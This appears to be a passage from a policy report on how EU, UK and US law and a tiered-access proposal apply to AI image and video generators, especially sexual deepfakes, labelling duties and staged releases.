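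In *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, Chai Toh and Vasu Raj Jain propose that regulators such as national AI safety institutes, not developers, sort systems into three tiers and set the terms of access to each. Anyone could use the systems meant for learning, even anonymously, because developers would deliberately limit their abilities. People using more capable systems for research and development would have to register, and perhaps prove their identity. Only vetted organisations could use the most powerful systems, through interfaces that record the organisations' activity.

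A regulator would rate each system from 1 to 3 on four scales: how capable it is, how independently it acts, how serious the consequences are in its field, and what it is for and how safely it behaves. The highest rating decides the tier, so a system that scores 1, 1, 2 and 1 belongs in tier 2.

Toh and Jain wrote the proposal for language models and the agents built on them, and it fits deepfakes less well. An image generator that can undress a person in a photograph may have no biology capabilities and take no actions of its own, so it would score low on capability and independence. A regulator could still put it in a higher tier because of its use or its weak safeguards, but would need criteria for sexual abuse and impersonation that the paper does not include. Otherwise the generator might be placed in tier 1, where Toh and Jain consider anonymous use and open weights appropriate.

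The paper acknowledges other limits. The plan depends on institutions that can run it and on evaluation methods that are still new. It would concentrate the most capable AI in fewer hands. Weights would still leak, and developers in some countries would publish theirs anyway, so regulators would have to cooperate across borders. Stable Diffusion has already shown how much the open publication of weights matters for media generators.

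### European rules on labels and intimate images

No such system of tiers exists in law, but the European Union now regulates image, video and voice generators more directly than when most of these systems came out. Article 50(2) of the AI Act requires developers to mark synthetic images, video, audio and text as made or altered by AI, in a format that software can read.

The EU delayed this duty for older systems. According to Lewis Silkin (2026), a law firm, systems on the market before 2 August 2026 had until 2 December to comply, while newer ones had to comply from 2 August. That grace period has just ended. OpenAI closed Sora's API in September, before its deadline. ChatGPT Images 2.5 came out that month and probably had to comply as soon as it launched in Europe.

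The AI Act also requires the marks to be as robust as is technically feasible. Without fuller published tests, outsiders cannot easily judge whether OpenAI and ByteDance meet that standard. Separately, anyone who uses AI to make a deepfake must disclose that they did so, unless they are acting in a purely personal capacity. A teenager who posts a fake clip of a classmate for fun would probably not have to disclose it.

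On 2 December a more important rule for sexual deepfakes took effect. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) bans developers from marketing a system that makes realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material, in two situations:

- The developer intends the system to make such material.
- Users can foreseeably and repeatedly make it without significant technical changes, and the developer lacks adequate safeguards to prevent this and to correct misuse that people observe or report.

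The regulation also bans people and organisations covered by the Act from using a system to make this material. AlgorithmWatch (2026), a campaign group, had supported adding sexual deepfakes to the Act's list of banned practices because existing laws, such as the Digital Services Act, mainly dealt with how the images spread on platforms. The new ban applies earlier, when the developer puts the generator on the market. AlgorithmWatch also called for mandatory consent requests before a system depicts a real person. Under the final text, only systems intended to make intimate material are expected to have a way to collect and prove consent.

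The ban would not cover everything Grok generated in January. It applies to images that show exposed intimate parts or sexually explicit activity, and the regulation's introduction excludes realistic pictures of partly undressed people whose intimate parts are not visible. Many of Grok's pictures of women in bikinis would therefore fall outside the ban, however humiliating they were. The full nudity that AI Forensics found in Grok's app and on its website is much closer to what the ban covers.

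Safeguards that count towards compliance include cleaning the training data, filtering outputs, restricting use and detecting abuse. Under the regulation, developers must be able to show that their measures prevent the material or make it sufficiently unlikely, which gives them a strong reason to test before release. Red teamers may also test for child abuse material where national law gives them a legal defence.

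Under the regulation, which corrections are reasonable for an open-weight model depends partly on how it was released. But switching off a safety filter in the settings would probably not count as a significant technical change, so a developer that relied on a removable filter, as Stability AI did in 2022, would be taking a legal risk. Regulators have had only days to apply the ban, and it is not yet clear how they will treat a model that users must train on new faces before it can copy them.

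### Staged access in the EU code of practice

The EU comes closest to recommending staged release in the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which lists "staging the access to the model" among eight examples of safety measures. A developer might first give API access to vetted users, admit more people as it monitors use, or initially withhold the weights. Signatories promise to take appropriate measures, but they may choose others from the list or use new ones instead of staging access.

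The code is voluntary, as Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer* explains, and developers may show that they comply with the AI Act in other ways. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the mandatory duties behind the code, for example by demanding information or having a model recalled, according to Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

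The European Commission's *General FAQ* counts models that turn text into images or video as general-purpose models if their training took more than 10²³ floating-point operations (basic calculations). But the code's safety chapter, which contains the advice on staging, covers only models with "systemic risk". The AI Act presumes such a risk above 10²⁵ operations, a hundred times as many, though Gipiškis and colleagues note that a model can also qualify for other reasons, such as its capabilities. A video generator trained with 5 × 10²⁴ operations would therefore be a general-purpose model but reach only half the threshold for presumed systemic risk.

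Developers rarely publish how much computing they used, so outsiders often cannot tell whether a generator is above the threshold. An image generator built into a large language model, as in GPT-4o, is more likely to be covered than a separate one, because all the computing used for the model counts.

For models it covers, the code addresses several complaints about staged releases. Developers must define measurable levels of risk and go ahead only if the risk is acceptable. They can use growth in the number of users as a trigger for new tests. They must also give independent evaluators free access, including to the version with the fewest safeguards, and normally may not delay publication of the findings by more than 30 business days. The first Sora's testers had no such right. But developers send their full reports to the EU's AI Office, and the public gets at most a summary, and only where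 one is necessary.

### British and American duties

Britain's Online Safety Act 2023 requires a company to assess the risk of illegal content on its service before making a significant change to the service's design or operation. If children are likely to use the service, the company must also assess the risks to them. It must then take proportionate steps against the risks it finds. Adding a tool that lets users edit strangers' photographs and post the results would very probably count as a significant change.

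The Act is aimed mainly at search engines and services where users can see what others post. A generator with a public feed, such as the Sora app, fits that description better than one that shows each picture only to the person who asked for it. Ofcom's Grok case, for example, covers X but not xAI. The Commission's case against X concerns the comparable EU duty under the Digital Services Act.

In the United States, the federal Take It Down Act of 2025 deals with intimate images after someone has made them. The act makes it a crime to knowingly publish such images of a person without consent, including realistic AI fakes. Since 19 May 2026, platforms that host users' posts have had to remove an image within 48 hours of a valid request and make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission enforces the removal duty.

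This duty started more than four months after the surge of Grok images and about three weeks after OpenAI closed the Sora app. It can reduce the spread of a deepfake, but only after the person shown in it finds and reports it. The Act does not require developers to test a generator before release, and its removal duty does not cover pictures made and kept on a private device. Like the European ban, the Act mostly leaves out pictures of adults in swimwear.

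### Can a developer avoid these duties with a preview?

None of these laws requires staged release, so a company that meets its other duties may open a generator to everyone on the first day. The European ban on intimate images may still encourage staging, since a developer that doubts its filters could restrict who uses the system or which photographs they upload. But the ban has no exception for systems with few users, so a developer that limits access by invitation would still need adequate safeguards.

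Calling a public product a "research preview" does not exempt it from the EU's AI Act either. The Act's main duties for developers begin when they place a system on the EU market or put it into service, and a free product can count. The European Commission has published guidelines on what it means to place a general-purpose model on the market. The Act excludes research and testing before that point, as well as systems made solely for scientific research, but neither exclusion covers an app that anyone can sign up for.

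A private test is harder to classify. The AI Act's exclusion for testing does not cover tests in real-world conditions, so a developer that gives hundreds of outside artists a generator for ordinary creative work cannot assume it is exempt. British and American law depend on what a service does rather than how finished it is. If Sora 2 returned as a "preview" with a public feed, OpenAI would have to assess the risks before letting British users join, and in the United States it would have 48 hours to remove an intimate deepfake after a valid request.
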